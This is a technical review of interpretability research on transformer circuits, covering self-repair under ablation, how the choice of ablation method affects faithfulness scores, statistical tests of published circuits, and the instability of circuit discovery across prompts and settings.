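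To measure how much of the repair comes from weaker copy suppression, Gupta and colleagues also ablated the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. The rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and changes in all other heads and MLP blocks for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The copy suppression heads had subtracted 0.41 logits in the intact model, so ablating the ten heads removed most of that subtraction.

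### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is a release of this kind. In their view, the components that seem to respond to an ablation are doing what they did before, and only their input has changed. The researchers varied the strength of the signal in steps, because comparing only the intact and ablated states cannot test this claim.

Their main task was to judge statements as true or false, and they used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, the researchers identified one or two neurons that carried more than half of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. They call these neurons the core. They then set the core to a series of values, which they describe by a dose, λ:

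- At λ = +1, the core has its normal value for the statement.
- At λ = 0, it is halfway between its values for the two statements, so it carries no information about which one the model is reading.
- At λ = −1, it has its value for the partner statement, so its signal favours the wrong verdict.

At each dose, they measured how much a later part of the model supported the right verdict. These parts were "directions", meaning single neurons or fixed patterns in what a head or MLP block writes. The measured contributions roughly followed a straight line:

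E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is the change in its contribution per unit of dose. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

Suppose a direction has own = 0.5 and γ = −2, and both stay fixed as λ changes. In the intact model it contributes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so it lowers the margin. It contributes 0.5 at λ = 0 and 2.5 at λ = −1. A researcher who saw only the first two values might well call the direction a recruited backup, because it began to support the answer once the core's signal was gone. The rise from −1.5 to 0.5 is also 2 logits, so if the core had contributed 3, removing its signal would have lowered the margin by only 1, as in the earlier example.

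A counterweight can support the answer overall. With own = 3 and γ = −2, a direction contributes 1 in the intact model and 3 at λ = 0, so it supports the answer in both cases, but less when the core's signal is present.

On this account, the usual ablation methods also apply a dose, but the researcher does not choose it. If m is the midpoint between the core's two values and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the current statement, setting the core to v gives a dose of λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. For example, a core neuron might have a value of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Zero ablation would then distort the signal on both statements rather than neutrally remove it, giving a dose of −4 on the true statement, far beyond a full reversal, and +4 on the false one, which exaggerates the right signal.

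Mean ablation is close to neutral on average across a balanced set of prompts, but it can be far from neutral on individual prompts. Resample ablation gives a value near +1 when the replacement comes from a statement of the same kind, and near −1 when it comes from the opposite kind. Some of the noise in earlier studies may therefore be variation in dose, although Ahmad and colleagues did not rerun those studies to check.

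### Evidence for the dose account

Of the 81 directions the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted each line to the contributions at doses +1, 0 and −1, then tested its predictions against the contributions measured at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9 per cent of the direction's range.

The researchers describe the 68 directions as following the law, but that count comes from a test of whether the slope is zero, not whether the response is straight. A curve through the three original points predicted the responses at the new doses better than the line did. The data therefore support a smooth, nearly linear response within this range. Beyond λ = −1, the response levels off and the line no longer fits. The ratio of counterweights to relays does not describe these models as a whole, because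 the researchers selected directions that raise or lower the scores of words about truth and falsity.

The test on GPT-2 small used a circuit that other researchers had already described. Ahmad and colleagues treated two of the name movers as the core and measured the ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy suppression head, had the steepest slope, at −0.89, seven times the next largest. Two of the remaining three heads barely responded. The third, the other negative name mover, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers controlled head 10.7 along with the core.

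LayerNorm explained at most 4.5 per cent of the changes checked. Rushing and Nanda's larger estimate is compatible with this result, because deleting a component usually shrinks the residual stream, whereas replacing the core's value with one from another statement does not necessarily do so.

Ahmad and colleagues note that they studied one main task at a single answer position, and that ten heads in one small model cannot show how far the law generalises. They also acknowledge that a component could have almost no connection to the core's signal in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Their results show that many apparent backups are counterweights, but do not rule out that models sometimes recruit a backup in this way.

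### Are the backup heads recruited?

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the backup name movers as dormant heads that an ablation activates. Removing the three name movers reduced the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct effect of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers then held the backup heads at their values from the intact model, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the change in these heads causes part of the repair. About 80 per cent of the growth in the backup heads' importance remained when the researchers held LayerNorm's normalisation fixed, so LayerNorm doesn't explain most of that growth.

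This is good evidence that the backup heads matter after an ablation, but not that they were dormant before it. As a group, they already contributed 0.57 logits. Their two values also fit a counterweight with own = 1.68 and γ = −1.11, if removing the name movers counts as a dose of 0. Any two points lie on a line, so only intermediate doses can distinguish a gradual response from a switch. Gong and colleagues came close to such a test by removing the name movers progressively. The backup response grew with each removal, which looks more gradual than switch-like, although the number of missing heads is only a rough measure of dose.

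The two papers' factual claims therefore differ less than their wording does. "Recruited" fairly describes a head whose contribution triples, provided the word does not imply that the head has changed its function.

Experiments on Pythia models suggest that self-repair comes partly from copy suppression heads opposing the answer less and partly from backup heads supporting it more, in proportions that vary with the model. Gupta and colleagues removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each model, then held selected groups of later heads at their values from before the ablation. In the 410-million-parameter model, the margin did not fall with nothing held fixed, fell by 0.08 with the backup heads fixed, and fell by 0.73 with the copy suppression heads fixed as well. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the margin fell by 0.58 with nothing held fixed and by 0.88 with the backup heads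 fixed.

### Why trained models repair themselves

It is unclear why training would produce self-repair, since language models normally run with all their heads intact. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was the cause, but McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without it, so this cannot be a general explanation. Dropout could still strengthen the effect in models trained with it.

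McGrath and colleagues suggest a variant, "natural dropout". If training updates occasionally break a component by accident, a network that can tolerate the damage would have an advantage. They present this as conjecture and did not test it.

Rushing and Nanda discuss a different idea, iterative inference, in which each layer updates a draft answer in the residual stream to reduce its remaining error. Several heads in different layers may be able to make the same update, and the first one to make it also produces a signal that the update is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal never appears and a later head makes the update.

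Some experiments fit iterative inference well. Some heads in GPT-2 Medium write less when researchers add the head's own output to its input, as if the job were already complete. The backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, and they do so in the IOI task when they receive the input that the name movers normally get. But other heads write more when their own output is added to their input. Previous token and induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair, and circuits such as the IOI circuit rely on heads in different layers doing different jobs in order, so iterative inference may explain some tasks and not others.

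Gupta and colleagues propose that suppression corrects an overshoot. In the four smaller Pythia models they tested, the margin rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the output. The larger models also had less copy suppression, about 0.2 logits at 12 billion parameters compared with 1.1 at 410 million. Overshoot and suppression tended to develop together during training, but nobody has yet intervened in training to test whether one causes the other. The measured overshoot also depends on how researchers read predictions from the middle layers.

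Explaining self-repair as correction fits the dose account, because a component that reduces an excess will do less when the excess is gone. Self-repair would then be a side effect, with no purpose of its own. LayerNorm is the clearest example. Rushing and Nanda write that they first assumed models were repairing themselves intentionally, but later suspected that some cases merely resulted from pushing a model into states it never normally enters.

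### What self-repair does to importance scores

Self-repair lowers the scores components get from single ablations, by different amounts for different components. Suppose head A directly contributes 3 logits and the model restores 2 of them after ablation, while head B contributes 1.5 and the model restores none. A scores 1 and B scores 1.5, so the search ranks B above A, even though A has the larger direct effect. With a threshold of 1.2, the search would leave A out of the circuit.

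Rushing and Nanda think that self-repair often does limited damage to circuit discovery. The goal is only to decide whether each component belongs in the circuit, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so their measured effects stay above the threshold even after partial repair. A search is more likely to miss borderline components, or components in narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete, such as the IOI task when a researcher ablates the name movers.

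Self-repair also varies with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models that had each lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution to ablation. The 410-million-parameter model restored slightly more than the full loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model restored only about 0.12 logits. A single-ablation score could therefore be badly misleading for a small model and fairly accurate for a larger one.

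A low score also doesn't show what the component did in the intact model. If removing a head with a large direct effect changes nothing, one could call the head either unimportant or important but replaceable. Rushing and Nanda point out that its "true effect" is then unclear. Reporting both the direct and total effects at least shows the discrepancy that needs explaining.

Ablating a backup head on its own also understates its role, as in the IOI circuit. Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. Given one of the eight known backup heads and one other head, this method ranks the backup higher 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing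 them did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

They then added the eight highest-ranked heads to a circuit that lacked backups. This reduced the gap between the circuit's and the full model's responses to losing the name movers from 0.47 to 0.24 logits, slightly better than the 0.30 for Wang and colleagues' circuit. But the method has to start from a known set of main components, so it cannot help if self-repair caused an earlier search to miss them.

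## Published circuits measured again with other methods

Self-repair makes a component's importance depend on what else the researcher has ablated. A whole circuit's faithfulness score also depends on experimental details that have little to do with the circuit. Miller and colleagues showed this by repeating the faithfulness tests on three published circuits with different settings.

### Six choices in an ablation experiment

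Miller and colleagues describe any ablation experiment on a circuit by six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Attention heads and MLP blocks, or finer units such as neurons and learned features |
| Target | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Value | Zero, mean, resampled or random noise |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those the circuit names |
| Direction | Remove information from a run on the original prompt, or restore it in a run on the altered prompt |
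| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

The last two choices determine what counts as success. For example, a researcher can test whether a circuit is enough for the behaviour by running the original prompt and ablating everything outside the circuit, or by running the altered prompt and restoring only the circuit's activations. The second test is more lenient because the restored information can also reach the output through edges outside the circuit.

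### Three circuits, three sets of scores

Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87 per cent for the IOI circuit by mean-ablating nodes at specific token positions. But they had defined the circuit by its edges, so their test kept some connections that the circuit leaves out.

Miller and colleagues ablated the edges instead, and the median score rose well above 100 per cent, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The circuit is supposed to match the model, so a score above 100 per cent is no improvement on 100. It suggests that the omitted edges normally reduce the margin. The researchers found this score concerning because edge ablation at specific positions is the test that corresponds most closely to the original claim.

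Resampling gave lower faithfulness scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, not only those outside the circuit's specification, also lowered the score. The score depended on the order of the names in the prompt and the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

The arithmetic matters too. Wang and colleagues averaged the margins over all prompts and then computed a percentage. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a much higher result. An invented example shows why:

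| | Model's margin | Circuit's margin | Margin recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000% |
| Average | 2.05 | 2 | 98% or 538% |

The ratio of the averages is 98 per cent, while the average of the ratios is 538 per cent. The second prompt dominates the average of the ratios because the model's own margin on that prompt is close to zero. In the real data, some prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent, and others scored below zero.

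*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) argues that such extreme scores are largely harmless. The paper finds that a circuit's measured error tends to be largest where the model's own behaviour is weakest, so the worst scores arise mostly because the metric divides by the strength of that behaviour. This explains the outliers well, but it less clearly explains the variation among ordinary prompts. In the IOI tests, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points.

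The Docstring circuit comes from a four-layer, attention-only model and predicts the next argument name in a Python function's docstring. In the original test, which resampled nodes at every position, the circuit got 58 per cent of prompts right, compared with 56 per cent for the full model. With edge ablation, the circuit scored much better when the replacement values were mean activations than when they were resampled ones. Restricting the circuit to the token positions in its definition lowered the score considerably, so the model probably does relevant computation at other positions.

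The third circuit is for recalling which of three sports a famous athlete plays, in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Its accuracy was 0 per cent under resampling, far lower than under mean ablation. Random guessing would score 33 per cent, and the model scores roughly the same when everything is replaced with means. Resampling scores lower because the resampled activations come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues add that this result does not refute the original study, whose aim was to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

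### The ablation as part of the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not determine a correct circuit, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task, as in the earlier Colosseum example. For the IOI circuit, zero ablation also tests for the components that signal that a name should come next, because it removes that signal, whereas mean ablation leaves it in place.

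The choice of ablation also affects how researchers judge search methods. An earlier study tested three automatic methods on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, and none fully recovered the correct circuit. However, the comparison was mismatched because the methods searched with resampling, while the reference circuits contained the edges needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both the search and the reference circuits, and made all three methods score edges, each method recovered the reference circuits perfectly.

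How well an ablation tests a claim depends on the claim. The test should match whatever the claim specifies, including token positions, and where the claim leaves the choice open, a paper should specify the task.

Circuits can be ranked unfairly even when they are all tested with the same ablation method. Geng and colleagues edited known reference circuits to create alternatives of equal size, then compared their faithfulness scores with how well they reproduced the model's behaviour on held-out prompts. Some alternatives scored higher than the reference but reproduced much less of the behaviour. This also happened with resampling, so avoiding zero and mean ablation does not solve the problem.

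### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned the usual criteria into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- Equivalence requires the circuit to be about as likely to outscore the full model on a random prompt as to do worse. The researchers allowed a deviation of 10 percentage points from one half.
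- Independence requires that, once the circuit is ablated, the damaged model's scores carry no information about the intact model's scores on the same prompts.
- Minimality requires every edge to matter more than an irrelevant one. To estimate what an irrelevant edge does, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from them. An edge passes if removing it has a larger effect than at least 90 per cent of these removals.

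The tests covered two circuits compiled from known programs and four that researchers had discovered in trained models. One discovered circuit performs the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. Another, the induction circuit, continues repeated sequences in a small two-layer model.

| Circuit | Prompts on which it outscores the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
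|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Always tied | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The Docstring entry is unclear because the paper's main text reports that the circuit is minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from irrelevant ones.

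The equivalence test is very demanding, and it does not account for the size of the difference. A circuit that recovered 99 per cent of the margin on every prompt would never outscore the model, so it would fail. The independence test can be too lenient, because a circuit passes when the data do not reveal a dependence. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their test misses a dependence, and the induction data contained only 40 sequences.

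Removing the least important edges, about half of the total, left the greater-than circuit equally faithful. Removing the least important 20 per cent or so of the IOI circuit's edges had little effect.

The circuits did better when compared with random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the full model's edges. The other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30 per cent. These results are hard to attribute to luck, even though the circuits fail most of the strict tests.

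Ablating any of the four circuits also did more damage than ablating an equally large random selection from the rest of the model. But for the IOI and greater-than tasks, resampling only the circuit did more damage than resampling the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. One possible reason is that resampling everything runs the model on the altered prompt, while resampling only part mixes signals from two prompts. Large damage therefore does not prove that a circuit contains everything the task needs.

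### Searching for the worst inputs

An average can also hide prompts on which a circuit behaves quite differently from the model. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), searched for such prompts using the IOI, Docstring and greater-than circuits. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 original prompts with each of 1,000 altered ones and tested the circuit on all one million pairs, replacing all activations outside the circuit with those from the altered prompt.

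They measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(M ‖ C) = Σ p_M(t) log [p_M(t) / p_C(t)]

where p_M(t) and p_C(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token t. The divergence is 0 when the two agree exactly. It is large when the circuit gives a very low probability to a token that the model favours.

The original studies used altered prompts that matched the unaltered ones in most respects. In the IOI task, for example, both prompts had the same place and object. Instead, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any pairing of prompts, because the published explanation does not involve the place or object. They also ran a version with the original matching.

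| Circuit | Any pairing: mean | Any pairing: maximum | Matched: mean | Matched: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

If the model were certain of one token and the divergence used natural logarithms, the circuit would give that token a probability of about 55 per cent at a divergence of 0.59 and about 0.015 per cent at 8.83.

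The prompts on which the circuit does worst look ordinary. In the original prompt of one matched pair, Stephen and Jacob had a lot of fun at the house, and Jacob gave a necklace to someone. The model continued with "Stephen", but the circuit strongly favored "Jacob". The KL divergence compares the whole distribution over tokens, which is more than the IOI circuit was meant to explain, but here the circuit also fails at its original task of choosing between two names.

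Such failures are rare. On 99 per cent of the matched IOI pairs, the divergence was at most 2.49. A researcher who needs a guarantee about rare cases can estimate a high percentile of the error from a sample, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive how large that sample must be. With 1,282 independent samples, the researcher can be 95 per cent confident that the sample's 96th percentile is no lower than the true 95th. This does not limit how badly the circuit can do on the remaining 5 per cent.

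The researchers suggest that components outside the IOI circuit become active when the sentence mentions a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. These objects had especially high divergences, but with free pairing, four of the ten worst cases involved a basketball. The data set contained only eight objects, so it provides weak evidence for an explanation based on romance.

In seven of the ten worst Docstring cases, the replacement activations came from the same altered prompt, which had an argument called "file". The circuit usually answered "file", which was not in the original prompt, so parts of the model outside the circuit must be able to affect the answer strongly. By contrast, the greater-than circuit's first choice matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases with free pairing. The divergence was highest when the original prompt had a year such as 1694, which leaves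 few valid answers, and the replacement came from a year such as 1601, which allows nearly all of them.

These failures cannot result from dividing by a small margin, because KL divergence is not a ratio of margins. But the Docstring result raises a different question about the test, because "file" came from the replacement activations.

### Ablating with the least harmful constant

Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* says an ablation can do damage in two ways. It can delete information the model needs, or it can spoof, which means adding misleading information that makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or gives it contradictory signals. Only the damage from deletion measures what the component contributed. The circuit's answer of "file" looks like the result of spoofing.

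To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's activation with the constant that damages the model least:

a* = argmin_a E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the intact model's output on prompt X, M_A(X, a) is its output when component A has the value a, and L measures the difference between them. There is no formula for the constant a*, so the researchers start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it cannot contain information about which prompt the model was given.

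No replacement that is independent of the prompt does less damage on average than the best constant. Resampling from a random prompt, for instance, does the average damage of many fixed values, each of which does at least as much damage as the best constant.

For example, suppose a component outputs +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, and the damage is the squared difference between its original and replacement values. The best constant is 0, which causes a damage of 1 on every prompt. Resampling causes no damage when it draws the original value and a damage of 4 when it draws the other value, so the average is 2. Half of the damage from resampling therefore comes from spoofing. The best constant here is also the mean, but in a real model the two generally differ.

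On the IOI task, optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation. If the argument about spoofing is right, most of the damage measured by the other three, more common methods does not come from losing the component's information.

Optimal ablation also makes circuits look better. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits under each ablation method and compared the best 1,000-edge circuits. Optimal ablation left 62 per cent less damage than mean ablation, 88 per cent less than resampling, and 32 per cent less than taking each replacement from a closely matched altered prompt.

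The circuits that researchers had found by hand also compared better with the best available alternatives under optimal ablation. Under the other methods, an automatic search found IOI circuits that had fewer edges and did 84 to 85 per cent less damage than the handmade one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did only 29 per cent less damage, and the corresponding figure for the greater-than task was 42 per cent. Some of the poor scores of published circuits may therefore reflect the ablation method more than missing components.

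This only partly supports the handmade circuits. Li and Janson use agreement with those circuits as part of the justification for their method, so the agreement cannot also be independent proof that the circuits are right. Optimal ablation also fits its constants to the task, which helps a circuit more than other methods do. If every prompt in the Colosseum example mentioned the Colosseum, optimal ablation would miss component E for the same reason as mean ablation, so it too needs prompts that vary in the feature being studied.

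### Circuit discovery as statistical estimation

So far, the circuits were fixed and only the tests changed. But the choice of prompts and settings also affects which circuit a search finds in the first place. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat this as a problem of estimation. The importance of an edge e is an average over all possible pairs of original and altered prompts,

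μ_e = E[S(e, x, x′)]

where S is the effect of patching e on one pair. A researcher sees only a sample of pairs, so the circuit is an estimate with some uncertainty, much like the result of an opinion poll.

When exact effects were computed for every edge of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With a common gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The approximation thus adds considerable noise to the real variation between prompts.

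Next, they repeated the search on 100 data sets, each drawn at random with replacement from the original prompts. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, on three tasks: IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement. The average edge overlap between two circuits was 0.56, and the circuits' answers differed from the model's on 44 per cent of inputs. For circuits from paraphrased prompts, the overlap was 0.80 and the answers differed on 15 per cent of inputs. These averages exclude subject-verb agreement, because the researchers did not paraphrase its prompts.

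Changing the settings could have a larger effect. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings produced a circuit that overlapped only 0.086 with the median circuit across seven configurations. On the IOI task, the lowest such overlap was 0.071.

However, these IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, and their answers differed from the model's on 69 to 82 per cent of inputs. With so few edges, replacing even one or two of them greatly changes how much the circuits overlap. Disagreement between circuits is also less surprising when none of them reproduces the model's behaviour. The result is stronger evidence against this search procedure on this model than against the existence of a stable mechanism.

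Wu and colleagues show that a better search method can remove some of the instability. The standard method, EAP-IG, moves the input gradually from the altered prompt to the original, then multiplies an activation's total change by the average slope of the output with respect to that activation. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies the slope at each step by the activation's change in that step.

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays at 1. The slope is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second, so the activation changes the output by 2. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average slope of 1, which gives 1. CEAP multiplies the change by the slope within each step and adds the results, which gives the correct value, 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. When Wu and colleagues drew several samples of 1,000 prompts from the same pool, CEAP's circuits overlapped across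 samples at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

A better estimate did not make the circuits agree across sentence templates. In GPT-2 small, circuits for subject-verb agreement (the task Méloux and colleagues left out of their paraphrasing test) fell into two groups depending on the template, with almost no overlap. Here the variation seems to be in the model itself, so averaging over more prompts would mix two circuits instead of revealing one. Because a task can have countless templates, Wu and colleagues doubt that a comprehensive circuit for a whole task can always be found.

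Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much their circuits vary when they resample the data and change the settings. *CIRCUS* (2026) uses this variation to choose a circuit's edges. It runs the search with many configurations and sorts the edges into core, contingent and noise by how often each one appears. The frequencies still depend on which configurations the analyst includes, and the method's tests cover only models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and short factual prompts.

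### One task, 15,840 analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much an analyst's choices can affect the explanation. The study varied seven choices on the IOI task in GPT-2 small: the search objective, the ablation, the source of altered activations, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt format and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main experiment.

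The plan had 18,480 combinations, or specifications. The software crashed on one of the seven search objectives, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the size rule. The other 7,561 each gave a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour happens and how widely it is spread.

The chance that two specifications give different statements is

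F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where n_c is the number of specifications that give statement c, and N is the total. F was 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, with 41.1 per cent of specifications, attributed the behaviour to early layers and a widely distributed circuit. The next, with 28.5 per cent, attributed it to late layers and a sparse circuit.

The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of its edges, mainly because the circuits differed so much in size, from 10 to 10,000 edges. Even if a large circuit contains every edge of a small one, their overlap cannot exceed the smaller circuit's size divided by the larger's. By Mahale's counts, about 47 per cent of pairs differed in size by a factor of 25 or more, so they could not have had an overlap above 4 per cent. The low median is therefore poor evidence that the circuits use different mechanisms.

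Size also affects the statements. A small circuit might contain mostly the final steps of a mechanism, such as the name movers, while a large one also contains much of the earlier processing. "Late and sparse" and "early and distributed" could then describe parts of the same mechanism, although they would still contradict each other as answers to where the behaviour happens. Mahale checked how much disagreement remained between circuits of equal size and compared it with random circuits:

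| Comparison | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Equal size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Equal size, statement gives only the layers | 27.1% | 38.2% |

Discovered circuits are more stable than random circuits of the same size, with disagreement of 0.27 compared with 0.42, so the searches do find something about the model. The first row is a less fair comparison. Random circuits look more stable there because a large random selection touches nearly every component, so it always leads to the same statement.

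Their advantage comes from the smaller circuits, with 10 to 200 edges. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the random circuits gave more consistent statements, again because they were spread so evenly. Consistency alone therefore doesn't show that an explanation is good.

No single choice explained the disagreement. Fixing the evaluation metric reduced F the most, but only to 59.4 per cent. Fixing any other choice reduced it by at most about 3 percentage points.

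Mahale also tested whether the circuits were different versions of the same computation, in which case they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, but given their accuracies, almost all of this agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

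This is stronger evidence of disagreement than the edge overlap, but it is also limited. At the low end, the circuits' average accuracy was only 51 per cent, whereas GPT-2 small gets over 99 per cent of such prompts right. There is little reason to expect circuits that barely perform the task to fail on the same prompts. Although each setting came from published work, a careful researcher would not necessarily report every combination.

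The study's practical concern is regulation. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including an account of the system's "general logic". Mahale proposes accepting a circuit-based statement only if a large enough share of defensible analyses support it. Tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent would require shares of at least 95, 90 and 80 per cent. The most common statement has a share of 41.1 per cent, so it fails at all three. The Act does not set such a threshold, but it would clearly be a problem if two auditors filed contradictory accounts of the same system.

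The study covers one task in one small model, and Mahale makes no claim about larger models. When the paper appeared in August 2026, a smaller replication on Pythia-160M had been registered but not run.

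## Many nearly disjoint circuits for one task

Many of the conflicting circuits in the previous section barely did the task, so a poor search could explain why they differed. A poor search is less likely to explain circuits that all do the task well but share few edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* presents many such circuits for the IOI task, and an earlier study of very small networks suggests why they might exist.

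### Every circuit in a tiny network

In a small enough network, a researcher can test every possible circuit instead of searching for a good one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks trained on logic functions. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit alone, with the rest of the network deleted, and called it perfect if it made no errors.

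They found 85 perfect circuits. They interpreted each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or NOR, that matched its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

This count overstates the number of explanations that conflict. For one circuit in a similar network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations. Two of them differ only in whether a neuron computes "not both inputs are 1" or "not both inputs are 1, or both are 0". These agree on every input, because inputs that are both 0 already satisfy the first condition. Other interpretations do conflict. One neuron computes "not both 1" in some and "both 0" in others, depending on the threshold between low and high activation.

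Larger networks had more circuit interpretations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000, excluding networks where the method found none. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. Language models learn far more tasks than that, so they may have fewer alternative circuits for each task than a network trained only on XOR. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple circuits to disappear at larger scales should show why.

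### A search that avoids edges already used

The graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, far too many to test every circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* instead uses DiscoGP, a search method that Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, introduced. It gives each edge e an adjustable number l_e and turns this into a probability σ(l_e) that the edge is on. Gradient descent then adjusts these numbers, while the model's weights stay fixed, to minimise

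L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

where the λs set how much each term counts:

- L_fidelity = −Σ log p_C(ŷ | x), which is small when the circuit gives a high probability to the full model's answer ŷ on each prompt x.
- L_sparsity = (1/|E|) Σ_{e ∈ E} σ(l_e), the expected share of all edges E that are on.
- L_complete is smallest when the model without the circuit gives every possible answer the same probability. In this report's terms, it rewards necessity.
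- L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ_{e ∈ R} σ(l_e), where R contains the edges that earlier runs selected.

The overlap term is new. Turning on an edge in R adds a penalty of λ_s + λ_o, while turning on any other edge adds only λ_s, so the search reuses an edge only if avoiding it would worsen the other terms enough to outweigh λ_o.

DiscoGP zero-ablates the edges it leaves out, which Yu and colleagues prefer because patching can leave much of the original signal in place. On the IOI task, the patched signals had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction. Under zero ablation, a circuit from an older search method chose the right name on 51.6 per cent of prompts, about the same as guessing, while DiscoGP's circuit was always right. But zero ablation also changes the task the circuit must perform, as the Colosseum example showed.

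### Two circuits, then twenty

With the overlap penalty, the search found two circuits that both solve the IOI task perfectly:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. The researchers call this close to chance, but two random selections of the same sizes would share only about 46 edges, or 1.9 per cent. Without the penalty, two runs from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5 per cent, so the 4.1 per cent shows how different two good circuits can be, not how much the results of ordinary searches differ.

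The two circuits also differ much less in their components than in their edges, so they mostly connect the same components in different ways. Each includes around 70 per cent of the model's components, and 64.2 per cent of the components in either circuit are in both. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54 per cent on the same measure.

On eight other sets of prompts, the two circuits were between 91.3 and 100 per cent accurate and overlapped by between 5.1 and 11.0 per cent. Seven of these sets test grammar, for example whether the model continues "This woman sees these" with "eyes" or "eye", and the eighth is the Docstring task. The pattern also held in Pythia-160M, although the IOI circuits there were only about 80 per cent accurate.

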